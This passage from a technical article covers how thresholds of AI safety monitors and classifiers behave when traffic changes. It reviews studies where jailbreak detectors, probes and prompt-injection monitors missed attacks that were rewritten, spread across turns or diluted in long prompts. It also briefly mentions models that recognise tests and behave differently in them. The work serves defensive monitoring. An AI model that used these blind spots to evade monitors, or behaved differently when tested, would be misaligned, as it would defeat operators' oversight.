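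A filter in front of a monitor has the same effect. Suppose a filter removes 90% of benign coding-agent runs before the example monitor sees them, but keeps every harmful run and every benign run that would score above 3.09. The base rate among the remaining runs rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. The monitor raises the same alarms as before, and 44% of them are still correct. The false positive rate has risen from 0.1% to 1%, because the filter removed only benign runs that would not have raised an alarm. An engineer who combined the new base rate with the old likelihood ratio of 800 would wrongly expect 89% of alarms to be correct.

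### How much error rates vary in medicine

Some textbooks and tutorials treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of a test. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls them "inherently stable" for practical purposes, though it acknowledges that study design and population can affect them. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses that found a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about a third of them. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence. A rise in prevalence from 10% to 40% could therefore add 3 to 15 points to the false positive rate. The review compared studies of different patients, so it can't show that prevalence itself caused the difference. The spectrum effect is a likelier explanation.

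Error rates can also differ between patients in a single study. *Limitations of sensitivity, specificity, likelihood ratio, and bayes' theorem* (1997) examined an exercise test for coronary artery disease in 295 patients. Sensitivity was 64% in men and 30% in women, while specificity was 89% in men and 97% in women. Across all the groups compared, the likelihood ratio ranged from 3.8 to 17.0. For a patient with a 10% chance of disease, a positive result would raise that chance to 30% with the lowest ratio and 65% with the highest. Some of this variation is probably random, because only 88 patients did not have the disease and a few false positives could change the ratio considerably.

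Sometimes only one of the two error rates varies much. In *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings*, sensitivity stayed between 93% and 99.6% for 11 diagnostic strategies. Specificity ranged from 8% to 67% and was lower in settings where embolism was more common. Some of that range comes from differences between the strategies.

Performance can differ even between departments of the same hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found that 95% of the clinical measurements it examined were significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% were in intensive care. Differences in the number of patients could explain part of that gap. Fixed-rule scores were worse at separating patients with sepsis from those without it in departments where the measurements they used were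 less informative. The performance of machine-learning models declined less.

### One sepsis model at four health systems

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The model, made by the health-records company Epic, scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The researchers chose the threshold at each site that caught 60% of sepsis cases, then compared the other results, so they did not test a common threshold. The alarms per 1,000 visits in the table are calculated from their figures.

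| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sensitivity per visit | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate per visit | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Visits with an alarm, per 1,000 | 190 | 150 | 80 | 50 |
| Alerts to evaluate for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
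| Scores per patient, median | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

Adjusting for the base rate alone would not have predicted these results. Combining Emory's likelihood ratio with Michigan's slightly higher base rate of sepsis would have predicted that almost 30% of Michigan's alarms were correct, but 13% were.

Each site had adjusted the model to its own past patients, so a score of 30 may not mean the same thing in Oregon as at Emory. The study therefore can't show how one threshold would have performed across all the sites with an unadjusted model, though it does show that the sites still differed after local adjustment.

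Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections that patients bring with them than those that develop in the hospital. Michigan and Oregon had more complex patients, and fewer of their sepsis cases began in the emergency department. Length of stay probably matters too. When the researchers counted each score separately and looked four hours ahead, the false positive rate was 4% at both Michigan and MetroHealth. But a typical patient received 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth, so Michigan patients had many more chances of a false alarm.

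Two emergency departments in Houston used a fixed threshold of 6, the value Epic recommended for the model's first version. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) examined 145,885 visits there in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. When they counted only sepsis within six hours of an alert, the model caught 14.7% of cases and 7.6% of alerts were correct. Counting sepsis at any time during the visit raised these figures to 41% and 31%, but half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun. Earlier research on admitted patients found that the model caught 33% of cases at standard thresholds. Both the patients and the definition of sepsis in Houston differed from those Epic had used to develop the model, so it is impossible to tell how much each difference contributed to the poor result.

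### What carries over to AI monitors

The mechanisms behind the spectrum effect also apply to AI monitors. A test set of blatant attacks and recipe requests resembles the study that compared patients from two clinics, and will probably overstate how well a monitor performs. Layered monitors refer cases to one another. Longer runs have more chances to raise a false alarm, as longer hospital stays do.

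The size of the medical effects doesn't carry over to AI monitors. The review's estimate of up to half a point of specificity per point of prevalence doesn't help compare coding agents with consumer chat, because their base rates differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. Most of these medical tests also have false positive rates of several percent or more, while AI monitors often operate much further out in the tail of benign scores, where a small shift changes the false positive rate by a larger factor. For the example monitor, a rise of 0.5 in benign scores roughly doubles a false positive rate of 10%, but multiplies a rate of 0.1% by almost five and a rate of 0.001% by about eight. This may partly explain why monitors that flagged 1% of harmless prompts in one public collection of chats flagged up to 3.6% in another.

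The direction of the medical effects may not carry over either. In medicine, specificity tends to be lower where a disease is common, since patients there who don't have the disease often have a similar illness. A coding product could have very few harmful runs and still a high false positive rate, because much of its harmless work involves passwords and deleted files. Unlike most diseases, attackers can also adapt to the test by rewriting a prompt until it scores below the threshold, so sensitivity may fall just as attacks become more frequent.

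AI operators can save transcripts and score them again with a new monitor or threshold, while a hospital would have to call its patients back to test them again.

### Testing whether a threshold transfers

Before collecting any data, the engineer should confirm that the monitor version, the unit, the rule for combining scores and the definition of harm are the same for the new population. If the definition has changed, the engineer should first relabel the old test cases. If the operator has replaced the model whose activations a probe reads, the old threshold is meaningless, because the new model produces different activations.

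The engineer checks the false positive rate next, because benign cases are plentiful and small shifts affect this rate most. The engineer draws a random sample from the new population, has someone read the cases above the threshold, and counts those that aren't harmful as false alarms. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, it is nearly impossible to show that it is at most 0.1%, so the engineer has to accept a higher limit, such as 0.2%. If 10,000 benign cases produce 12 or fewer false alarms, the engineer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.2%. A monitor whose true rate is 0.1% will pass this test about four times in five. If benign scores had risen by 0.5, there would be about 48 false alarms, and the monitor would fail.

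The third quantity is sensitivity, and measuring it requires harmful cases from the new population. If these all come from the monitor's own alarms, the measured sensitivity will be 100% by construction. User reports, audits of low-scoring cases and staged attacks inside the new product are better sources. If 50 such cases are representative, catching 40 of them would rule out a fall from 80% to 63%. It also helps to record what kind of attack each case is. *Evidence base of clinical diagnosis* (2002) argues that the more varied a study's patients are, the more it can show about how a test will perform elsewhere. If sensitivity holds for each kind of attack but the mix has changed, the engineer can calculate the new overall figure by reweighting the kinds.

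The operator estimates the base rate last because a rough estimate is enough and calculating it from the alarm rate requires both error rates.

| Result in the new population | What it justifies |
|---|---|
| Both error rates hold, and the base rate is within a factor of two of the old one | Keeping the threshold, if errors are about as costly as before |
| Both error rates hold, but the base rate differs more | Moving the threshold with the cost rule, after checking the error rates at the new threshold as well |
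| The false positive rate holds, but there are too few harmful cases to measure sensitivity | Relying on the limit on false alarms, without claiming any particular sensitivity |
| The false positive rate has changed | Setting a new threshold on the new benign cases, then measuring sensitivity there |
| The false positive rate holds, but sensitivity has fallen | Keeping the threshold only if the remaining sensitivity is acceptable; otherwise lowering it or improving the monitor |

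The second row needs another check because error rates can match at one threshold and differ at another. A new kind of benign work might add many scores between 2.5 and 3 but none above 3.09. The false positive rate at 3.09 would hardly change, but an engineer who then lowered the threshold to 2.55 would get far more false alarms than expected.

Once the monitor is running, reviewers can compare the share of alarms that are correct with the share that Bayes' rule predicts. For the coding agents at a threshold of 3.09, about 44 of every 100 alarms should be for harmful runs. If only 14 are, benign scores have probably risen or the base rate is lower than the operator thought. A match is most convincing when the base rate has changed a lot. Van Amsterdam notes that if a model's error rates and calibration both stay the same in a new setting, the setting may be too similar to the old one to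 test anything. An engineer therefore learns little about whether a threshold will work for consumer chat by trying it on a second team's coding agents that have the same base rate and do the same kind of work.

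## How thresholds for AI monitors have transferred

In 2026, several research teams set a monitor's threshold on one kind of traffic, then measured its error rates on another. In most of these tests, the false positive rate rose well above its target, but in Anthropic's production traffic the alarm rate was below the target. In each test, the two kinds of traffic must therefore have differed in the kinds of cases they contained, not just in base rate.

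### From curated prompts to real users

Engineers can easily set thresholds on curated prompts, which people wrote or selected for a dataset, because these prompts are public and almost certainly benign. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested how such thresholds work on prompts from real users. It used five monitors on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The monitors detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model do what its developers trained it to refuse. Four of them read the model's internal state, and the fifth, a simple baseline, measures how unusual the text is.

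For each combination, they set the threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection. They then counted alarms on 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts.

| False positive rate on ToxicChat (target 5%) | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
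| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Unusual text (baseline) | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could raise a rate to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates are higher than that. The small sample isn't the main problem, because MTK raised fewer false alarms when the researchers set its threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat than when they set it on Dolly.

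Real prompts scored higher than Dolly prompts. For MTK and the linear probe, this may be partly because their benign training examples included other Dolly prompts. New Dolly prompts could then score unusually low, much as a probe's own training examples do.

On WildChat, the public collection of chats that Anthropic uses for its thresholds, the rate was above 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little, so a few attacks hidden among the benign prompts can't explain the result. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, but still imperfectly.

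Even two collections of real chats can need quite different thresholds. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, the thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat flagged more than 1% of LMSYS-Chat-1M. Bringing the rate on LMSYS-Chat-1M down to 1% required thresholds that flag only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat. With the stricter threshold, one monitor missed 270 of the 344 requests it should have caught, up from 162.

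### High AUROC, almost no detection

Tehabsim and colleagues then reset the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. This brought MTK's false positive rates on other ToxicChat prompts back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but on Llama 2 its average detection rate across twelve types of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. On Vicuna, the linear probe's average detection rate fell from 76.5% to 40.3%. The higher detection rates came from thresholds that also flagged 16% to 24% of real users' benign prompts.

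Some gaps are much larger than the averages show. The next table shows how MTK performed against one type of attack after the researchers reset its threshold.

| Model | AUROC | Share of attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Mistral | 0.981 | 100% |
| Vicuna | 0.850 | 2.6% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.918, a threshold that flags the top 5% of benign prompts can be higher than the scores of nearly all attacks. MTK caught one in 500 of these attacks on Llama 3. If its scores had followed two bell curves of equal width, as in the example monitor, it would have caught about 55% at the same AUROC and false positive rate.

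On Llama 2, MTK catches 11.4% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, so most of the attack scores must lie just below the threshold that gives the 5.4% rate. A small error in the threshold could therefore make the monitor miss most attacks of this type instead of stopping them. The rival monitor introduced at the start, whose harmful scores cluster around 3.11, has the same weakness.

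In 11 of the 16 pairings of a model with one of the four internal monitors, at least one type of attack had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20%. With a stricter target of 1% false alarms, the best internal monitor was the linear probe on Llama 3, which caught 41.6% of attacks on average and had an average AUROC of 0.938. MTK had a higher AUROC on the same model, 0.962, but caught 17.4%.

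Giving a monitor examples of the attacks it misses can help, but it also changes the scores of other prompts. MTK scores a prompt by comparing it with 800 malicious and 800 benign examples. The researchers replaced 200 of the malicious examples with ones that resembled the type of attack it had missed, then set the threshold again.

| Model | Missed type: caught before | Caught after | Other eleven types: caught before | Caught after |
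|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

The change worked on three models, though it made results somewhat worse for the other types, and it made all results worse on Mistral. Such results can also be unstable. In the first table, MTK caught all of these attacks on Mistral, but across 50 repetitions of the experiment the share it caught ranged from none to all, with a median of 30%.

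The attackers in this study used published jailbreaks and did not adapt them to the monitors, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often. The models are also small and old by current standards, so the exact percentages may not carry over to newer ones, but the bunching of scores does not depend on a model's size.

### From short prompts to very long ones

At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used short prompts to train most of the probes and to set all the thresholds. They tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, made by adding whole code repositories to ordinary coding requests and to attacks.

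| Probe | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Averages over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe (weighted average) | 0.3% | 0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Selected probe (highest short stretch) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
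| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

The first two probes seem interchangeable on short prompts, but they failed in opposite ways on longer ones. The first has far more chances to raise a false alarm in a longer prompt, while the second can miss a single harmful request because it barely changes the average.

The selected probe averages over stretches of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so one odd token has less influence and a short attack still stands out. It raised 10 false alarms on 812 long prompts, so its true false positive rate on such prompts could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 2.3%. That range is consistent with either no change from short prompts or a threefold rise. Training on long prompts gave similar error rates but was 22 times as expensive.

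The first probe might have worked with a separate threshold for long prompts. When the researchers gave misses less weight, which led to stricter thresholds, its false positive rate on long prompts fell from 82% to 23%, and it still missed fewer than 1% of long attacks. Part of this change may come from a different training run, because the researchers also used these weights to choose the best of 100 runs. Using the stricter threshold for all traffic would have been a bad choice, since the probe then missed 18% of short attacks.

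The selected probe handled changes in length, but it missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to test the monitors. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a monitor, missed 14% and 21% of these attacks, respectively.

### Harmless requests that resemble attacks

The same probe also raised false alarms much more often on defensive security work. Kramár and colleagues collected benign requests that look like attacks, such as questions about past security breaches or requests to check code for weaknesses. The probe flagged 6.7% of the single requests and 11.5% of the longer conversations, compared with 0.7% of ordinary coding requests. The samples were probably small, since the published percentages fit 10 alarms in 149 requests and 7 in 61 conversations, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

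An alarm is therefore much weaker evidence among security professionals. The probe catches 91.4% of short attacks, so the likelihood ratio of an alarm is about 130 among ordinary coding requests and 14 among the single requests that resemble attacks. If one request in 1,000 were harmful in both populations, about 12% of alarms on ordinary coding requests would be correct, compared with just over 1% of alarms on requests that resemble attacks.

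Other monitors had the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary requests, but 14% of single security requests and almost 20% of security conversations. An operator who sets a threshold on general traffic and then sells the product to security companies should expect many more false alarms, even if none of the new customers misuses it.

### From a public collection of chats to production

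Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen for assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat and later measured how much production traffic the classifiers refused.

| System | How it works | Refused in production |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | One classifier for prompts, another for replies | 0.073% |
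| Exchange classifier | One classifier reads replies together with prompts | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | A small classifier passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one | 0.036% |
| Final system | A probe passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier gives the clearest comparison between WildChat and production traffic because it has a single threshold. It refused about 0.038% of production queries, compared with the 0.1% expected from WildChat. In the cascade, only the larger classifier's threshold was set using WildChat, and the small classifier has to pass an exchange on before the larger one can refuse it. The cascade would therefore probably have refused less than 0.1% even if production traffic had been exactly like WildChat.

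The false positive rates can't be much higher than these refusal rates, but the reason they are below the target is less clear. People may try more provocative things in a public collection than in everyday use of Claude, or production may contain more routine work. The systems also protected different Claude models at different times, so differences between their users could explain some of the variation between rows.

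A refusal rate below the target means fewer users are refused, but the monitor may also catch fewer attacks than it could at the target rate. Suppose the example monitor's threshold of 3.09 flagged only 0.038% of benign production chats because they scored lower than the calibration sample, while attacks scored the same as before. The operator could lower the threshold to about 2.81, which would bring the false positive rate back to 0.1% and raise sensitivity from 80% to 87%.

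In a month-long trial from December 2025, the final system scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any of it. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier. The system then decided using a weighted average of the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, fewer than one in 100 of those the probe had passed on. An early version of the classifiers had refused 0.38%.

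Monitors with the same overall flag rate can also differ in how often they flag particular kinds of requests. When the researchers set a probe and two separate classifiers to each flag 0.1% of WildChat, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifiers did. A chemist could therefore get more refusals after a change of monitor, even if the overall rate stayed the same.

### From one set of tasks to another

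*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) studied a monitor for agents that answer email. Someone can plant an instruction in an email, and an agent that reads the email may pass the instruction on to other agents. The monitor compares each reply with the emails the agent has read and raises an alarm if they are too similar. Xiao used a harmless instruction to do a small sum and counted a reply as harmful if the next two agents both did the sum.

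Xiao set a threshold for each of two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, using 192 legitimate replies, and tested it on 192 others. The test replies answered new requests and drew on emails in new formats, but the four kinds of task were the same: acknowledging a message, quoting it, paraphrasing it and reusing it as a template.

| | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, default threshold, test replies | 70 of 192 (36%) | 98 of 192 (51%) |
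| False alarms, new threshold, calibration replies | 0 of 192 | 0 of 192 |
| False alarms, new threshold, test replies | 15 of 192 (7.8%) | 69 of 192 (35.9%) |
| Harmful replies caught, default threshold | 11 of 19 | None occurred |
| Harmful replies caught, new threshold | 1 of 19 | None occurred |

With the new threshold, the monitor flagged 7.8% of Luna's legitimate replies and 5.3% (1 of 19) of its harmful ones. If those rates are right, an alarm is slight evidence that a reply is legitimate, but 19 harmful replies are too few to be sure.

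No alarms in 192 independent replies would put the false positive rate below about 1.6%. But Xiao used 24 request templates eight times each, and replies to the same template tend to resemble each other. If the sample amounts to only 24 independent cases, the limit is about 12%. Luna's 7.8% would then be unsurprising, but Sol's 35.9% would still show that the new tasks were different. In an earlier experiment, where calibration and test replies shared templates, the new threshold raised no false alarms but missed all 13 harmful replies. Both the templates and the email formats changed in the later test, so its results can't show which change caused the false alarms.

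Almost all the false alarms were replies that quoted an email or reused it as a template, as the user had asked. At the default threshold, the monitor flagged every reply that did this correctly. This probably explains why it flagged more of Sol's replies than Luna's, since Sol completed 46 of its 48 template tasks and Luna only 8. Replacing an agent's model with one that follows instructions better can therefore raise the false positive rate, even if the monitor, users and tasks stay the same.

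No threshold would solve this problem, because whether copying is legitimate depends on what the user authorized, and the score contains no information about that. Half of Xiao's tasks involved copying, probably a larger share than in most people's email, so the rates are weak evidence about everyday use.

Xiao also found mistakes in the monitor's published error rates. The original software had estimated the rates at a threshold of 0.5 by interpolating between points on the ROC curve. Counting the alarms directly changed at least one error rate in each of the 21 versions of the monitor, and in one version the false positive rate fell from 50% to 1.5%. An engineer checking whether a threshold has transferred should first recount the alarms in the original test.

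Gao found a smaller failure on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for AI agents. Gao used 100 benign calibration cases to set a threshold that, after allowing for sampling error, should have kept the false positive rate below 9% with 95% confidence. The rate on 75 new benign cases was 18.7%. If the new cases had come from the same population, there would have been less than a 0.2% chance of this many false alarms.

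### Which way the errors went

| Source | Threshold set on | Tested on | False positive rate expected | Rate found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tehabsim and colleagues, MTK | Curated prompts | Real users' prompts | 5% | 11.6% to 27.2% |
| Kramár and colleagues, highest-token probe | Short prompts | Very long prompts | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Kramár and colleagues, averaging probe | Short prompts | Very long prompts | 1.05% | 0.5% |
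| Kramár and colleagues, selected probe | Short prompts | Very long prompts | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Cunningham and colleagues, exchange classifier | Public chats | Production traffic | 0.1% | About 0.04% at most |
| Xiao, new threshold | Legitimate email replies | Replies to new requests | Below 2% | 7.8% and 35.9% |
| Gao | Benign agent tasks | Other benign agent tasks | Below 10% | 18.7% |

New benign cases may look more or less suspicious to a monitor than the calibration cases did, and it is hard to predict which. WildChat seems to look more suspicious than Dolly or Anthropic's production traffic, but less suspicious than LMSYS. The two Gemini probes show that the direction of the shift can also depend on how the monitor combines its scores.

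The targets range from 0.1% to 10%, which makes the percentages hard to compare directly, so we convert each change into the shift in the example monitor's benign curve that would produce it. MTK's results correspond to an upward shift of 0.4 to 1.0 standard deviations, and the exchange classifier's to a downward shift of about 0.3. At a threshold meant for 0.1% false alarms, a shift the size of MTK's would give a false alarm rate of 0.4% to 2%, or 4 to 20 times the target. This conversion is only a rough guide, because real scores may not all shift by the same amount.

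An operator who is unsure can set the threshold on the most suspicious-looking benign traffic available. If that threshold is wrong, the monitor will probably raise too few alarms rather than too many. Users will prefer this, but the monitor will miss more attacks.

### Few alarms can mean few detections

Some of the monitors with the lowest false positive rates in these studies caught almost no attacks. On ToxicChat, only HiddenDetect on Mistral kept its false positive rate below 5%, at 2.6%. At that threshold it caught 3.7% of attacks, which is hardly better than flagging prompts at random. The averaging probe for Gemini raised half as many false alarms on long prompts as on short ones, but it missed 99% of attacks on the long prompts.

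Anthropic's refusal rates also don't measure detection, so Cunningham and colleagues measured it by paying people to attack the systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Refused in production | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
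| Previous generation | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

The previous generation refused the most traffic and had the highest rate of vulnerabilities. With so few vulnerabilities, the order of the other three systems could easily be due to chance. The vulnerability rates measure how hard it is to find an attack that works on most of the questions, not the share of harmful queries that raise an alarm.

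Even a measured sensitivity can overstate how much harm a monitor prevents. According to *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, every monitor in its main comparison caught a larger share of the harmful requests that the model refused than of those it answered. The difference grew under the stricter thresholds from LMSYS. To estimate how much harm a monitor prevents, an operator should therefore measure sensitivity on harmful requests that the model would have answered. Sensitivity measured in tests may also be a poor guide to sensitivity in use if models recognize tests and behave differently in them. Several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are already weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

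## Checking and resetting the threshold in use

New traffic can raise or lower a monitor's alarm rate, so an operator has to measure the rate again on live cases and keep measuring as users, models and attackers change. Most of this work is comparing counts with expectations and having people read a sample of cases.

### Running the monitor silently

A new monitor can first score live cases and record alarms without blocking anything or alerting anyone. Anthropic did this for a month with its final classifier system. The engineer should write down the expected alarm rate beforehand, because it is easy to explain away a surprising number afterwards. For the coding agents at a threshold of 3.09, the example monitor should raise about 180 alarms in 100,000 runs, and the count would fall between about 154 and 206 in 95% of such samples. If a few users cause most of the alarms, the count will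 vary more.

Alarms need to be counted separately for each population. Suppose again that 95% of cases are consumer chats and 5% are agent runs, all with a threshold of 3.09. If the false positive rate for agent runs doubled, total alarms over a million cases would rise by only about 5%, which could easily be chance, but alarms from agent runs would rise by more than half.

Reviewers then read a random sample of alarms and a sample of cases below the threshold, weighted toward higher scores, as in an audit of the base rate. They may be tempted to check too few cases below the threshold. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* tested software for detecting blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. Reviewers checked only 2.2% of the scans the software marked negative, so the study may have undercounted the clots the software missed.

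Harmful cases go through during a silent run, so if a miss would be very serious, the operator can keep the old monitor active in the meantime. A silent run also can't show how attackers will respond once the monitor starts blocking them.

### Reading a change in the alarm rate

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia detector that flags about 0.1% of chest X-rays for months, then 5% one week in January. There may be an outbreak, and the true rate may even be above 5%, because a detector trained when pneumonia was rare tends to underestimate the new rate. But a new X-ray machine could also cause such a jump.

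The same ambiguity affects AI monitors. Suppose alarms on the coding agents' runs roughly triple, from 1,800 per million to between 5,600 and 5,700. Any of these changes could be responsible:

| What changed | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Alarms per million runs | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs became almost six times as common | 80% | 0.1% | 5,600 | 82% |
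| 5% of runs are now security work, and the monitor flags 7.7% of it | 80% | 0.5% | 5,600 | 14% |
| A new model version raises every score by 0.5 | 91% | 0.5% | 5,700 | 16% |

An engineer can recognize the wave of harmful runs by reading 20 alarms. To tell new benign work from a new model version, the engineer can check whether the false alarms come from one kind of task or from all kinds. The engineer can also run old test transcripts through the new model and see whether their scores have changed.

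The alarm rate can stay steady even when something has changed. If a new attack added 1,000 harmful runs per million and they scored like benign ones, the monitor would raise about one more alarm. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while checks that used no labels found no significant change in its most important inputs. A check that used labels detected the decline soon after it began, but only if the labels arrived immediately. It lagged by several simulation steps of about 1.7 days each when labels were a week late, and it never detected the decline when they were months late.

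Even with a labelled sample, reviewers can miss a loss of sensitivity if the sample contains only alarms. Suppose attackers learn to score half a point lower, so sensitivity falls from 80% to 63%. The share of alarms that are correct falls only from 44% to 39%, and reviewers would have to read more than 450 alarms to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop. Staged attacks would reveal the loss much sooner.

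Many automatic drift detectors track the overall error rate, which changes with the base rate even when the monitor works as well as before. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, track sensitivity and specificity instead. Unlike detectors based on the error rate, theirs raised no extra false alarms when only class frequencies changed. They also warn about short time windows. A window of 1,000 coding-agent runs has a 37% chance of containing no harmful run, which leaves sensitivity undefined. Software that fills the gap with 0% or 100% creates sudden jumps on a dashboard. Showing no value is better, as is calculating sensitivity over the last 50 known harmful runs, however long they took to arrive.

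### Correcting for a new base rate

If only the base rate has changed, an engineer can estimate the new rate from unlabelled cases and adjust each case's probability of harm. Suppose a second check grades escalated runs as low, medium or high risk. When the engineer validated this check, 20% of escalated runs were harmful. The last column shows how many of 1,000 new runs received each grade.

| Grade | Share of harmful runs | Share of benign runs | Probability of harm at the old base rate | New runs |
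|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 70% | 3% | 460 |
| Medium | 30% | 25% | 23% | 270 |
| High | 60% | 5% | 75% | 270 |

At the old base rate, only about 160 of 1,000 runs would have had a high grade. The confusion-matrix method of Lipton and colleagues finds the base rate that would produce the new grades, given the old error rates. With several kinds of cases, it solves one equation for each possible output:

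share of cases with output i = sum over kinds j of [P(output i | kind j) × share of kind j]

With only two kinds of cases and two outputs, this is the Rogan–Gladen correction. Counting only a high grade as an alarm gives

new base rate = (27% − 5%) / (60% − 5%) = 40%

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) uses expectation-maximization (EM) to estimate the new base rate. The engineer starts with the old base rate as the estimate and repeats two steps until the estimate stops changing. The first step converts every new case's probability from the old base rate to the current estimate, using the same odds formula as for moving a probability between populations. The second step averages the converted probabilities to get the next estimate.

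| Round | Base rate going in | Low | Medium | High | Average, used in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3.4% | 23.1% | 75.0% | 28.1% |
| 2 | 28.1% | 5.3% | 31.9% | 82.4% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 6.7% | 37.5% | 85.7% | 36.3% |
| Final | 40% | 8.7% | 44.4% | 88.9% | 40% |

Both methods give 40%, so an engineer who acts on any run with at least a 30% chance of being harmful should now act on medium grades too.

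Lipton and colleagues prove that their confusion-matrix method works even if the monitor's outputs are biased or uncalibrated, provided that the old error rates still hold and the monitor separates the groups at all. EM, by contrast, needs accurate probabilities. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes both approaches as state of the art and cites evidence that EM does best after the classifier has been calibrated. Since AI monitors' probabilities are often unreliable, the confusion-matrix method is probably the safer default.

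Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on small neural networks trained on equal numbers of two classes. When one class made up only 10% of the new cases, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the confusion-matrix method 18.1%. EM's adjustment raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true base rate would have given. The confusion-matrix method was probably at a disadvantage, because Saerens and colleagues estimated the networks' error rates on the training data, where networks make fewer mistakes.

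An unnecessary correction adds noise, so Saerens and colleagues first test whether the new base rate explains the data significantly better than the old one. In their experiment, the test was significant in all 80 samples where the base rate had changed and in none of the 10 where it had not.

### Why both methods fail when the kinds of cases change

Now suppose the base rate is still 20%, but the benign runs include more security work and more of them get high grades. The 1,000 new runs could then have exactly the same grades as before.

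| | Harmful runs became more common | Benign work changed |
|---|---|---|
| True base rate | 40% | 20% |
| Benign runs with a high grade | 5% | 19% |
| Runs with low, medium and high grades | 460, 270, 270 | 460, 270, 270 |
| Base rate according to both methods | 40% | 40% |
| High grades that are for harmful runs | 89% | 44% |

Both methods assume that the distribution of grades within each group hasn't changed, so they attribute the whole change to the base rate. In the second column, the correction raises the probability that a run with a high grade is harmful from 75% to 89%, further from the true value of 44%. Reading 20 runs with high grades would show whether the correction is right, since about 18 would be harmful if it is and about 9 if the second column applies.

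Lipton and colleagues suggest a way to check the assumption without new labels. The engineer reweights the old labelled cases to the estimated base rate and tests whether they now resemble the new cases. Here, the grades would match perfectly, so the engineer would have to compare something else, such as the tasks or the tools the agents used.

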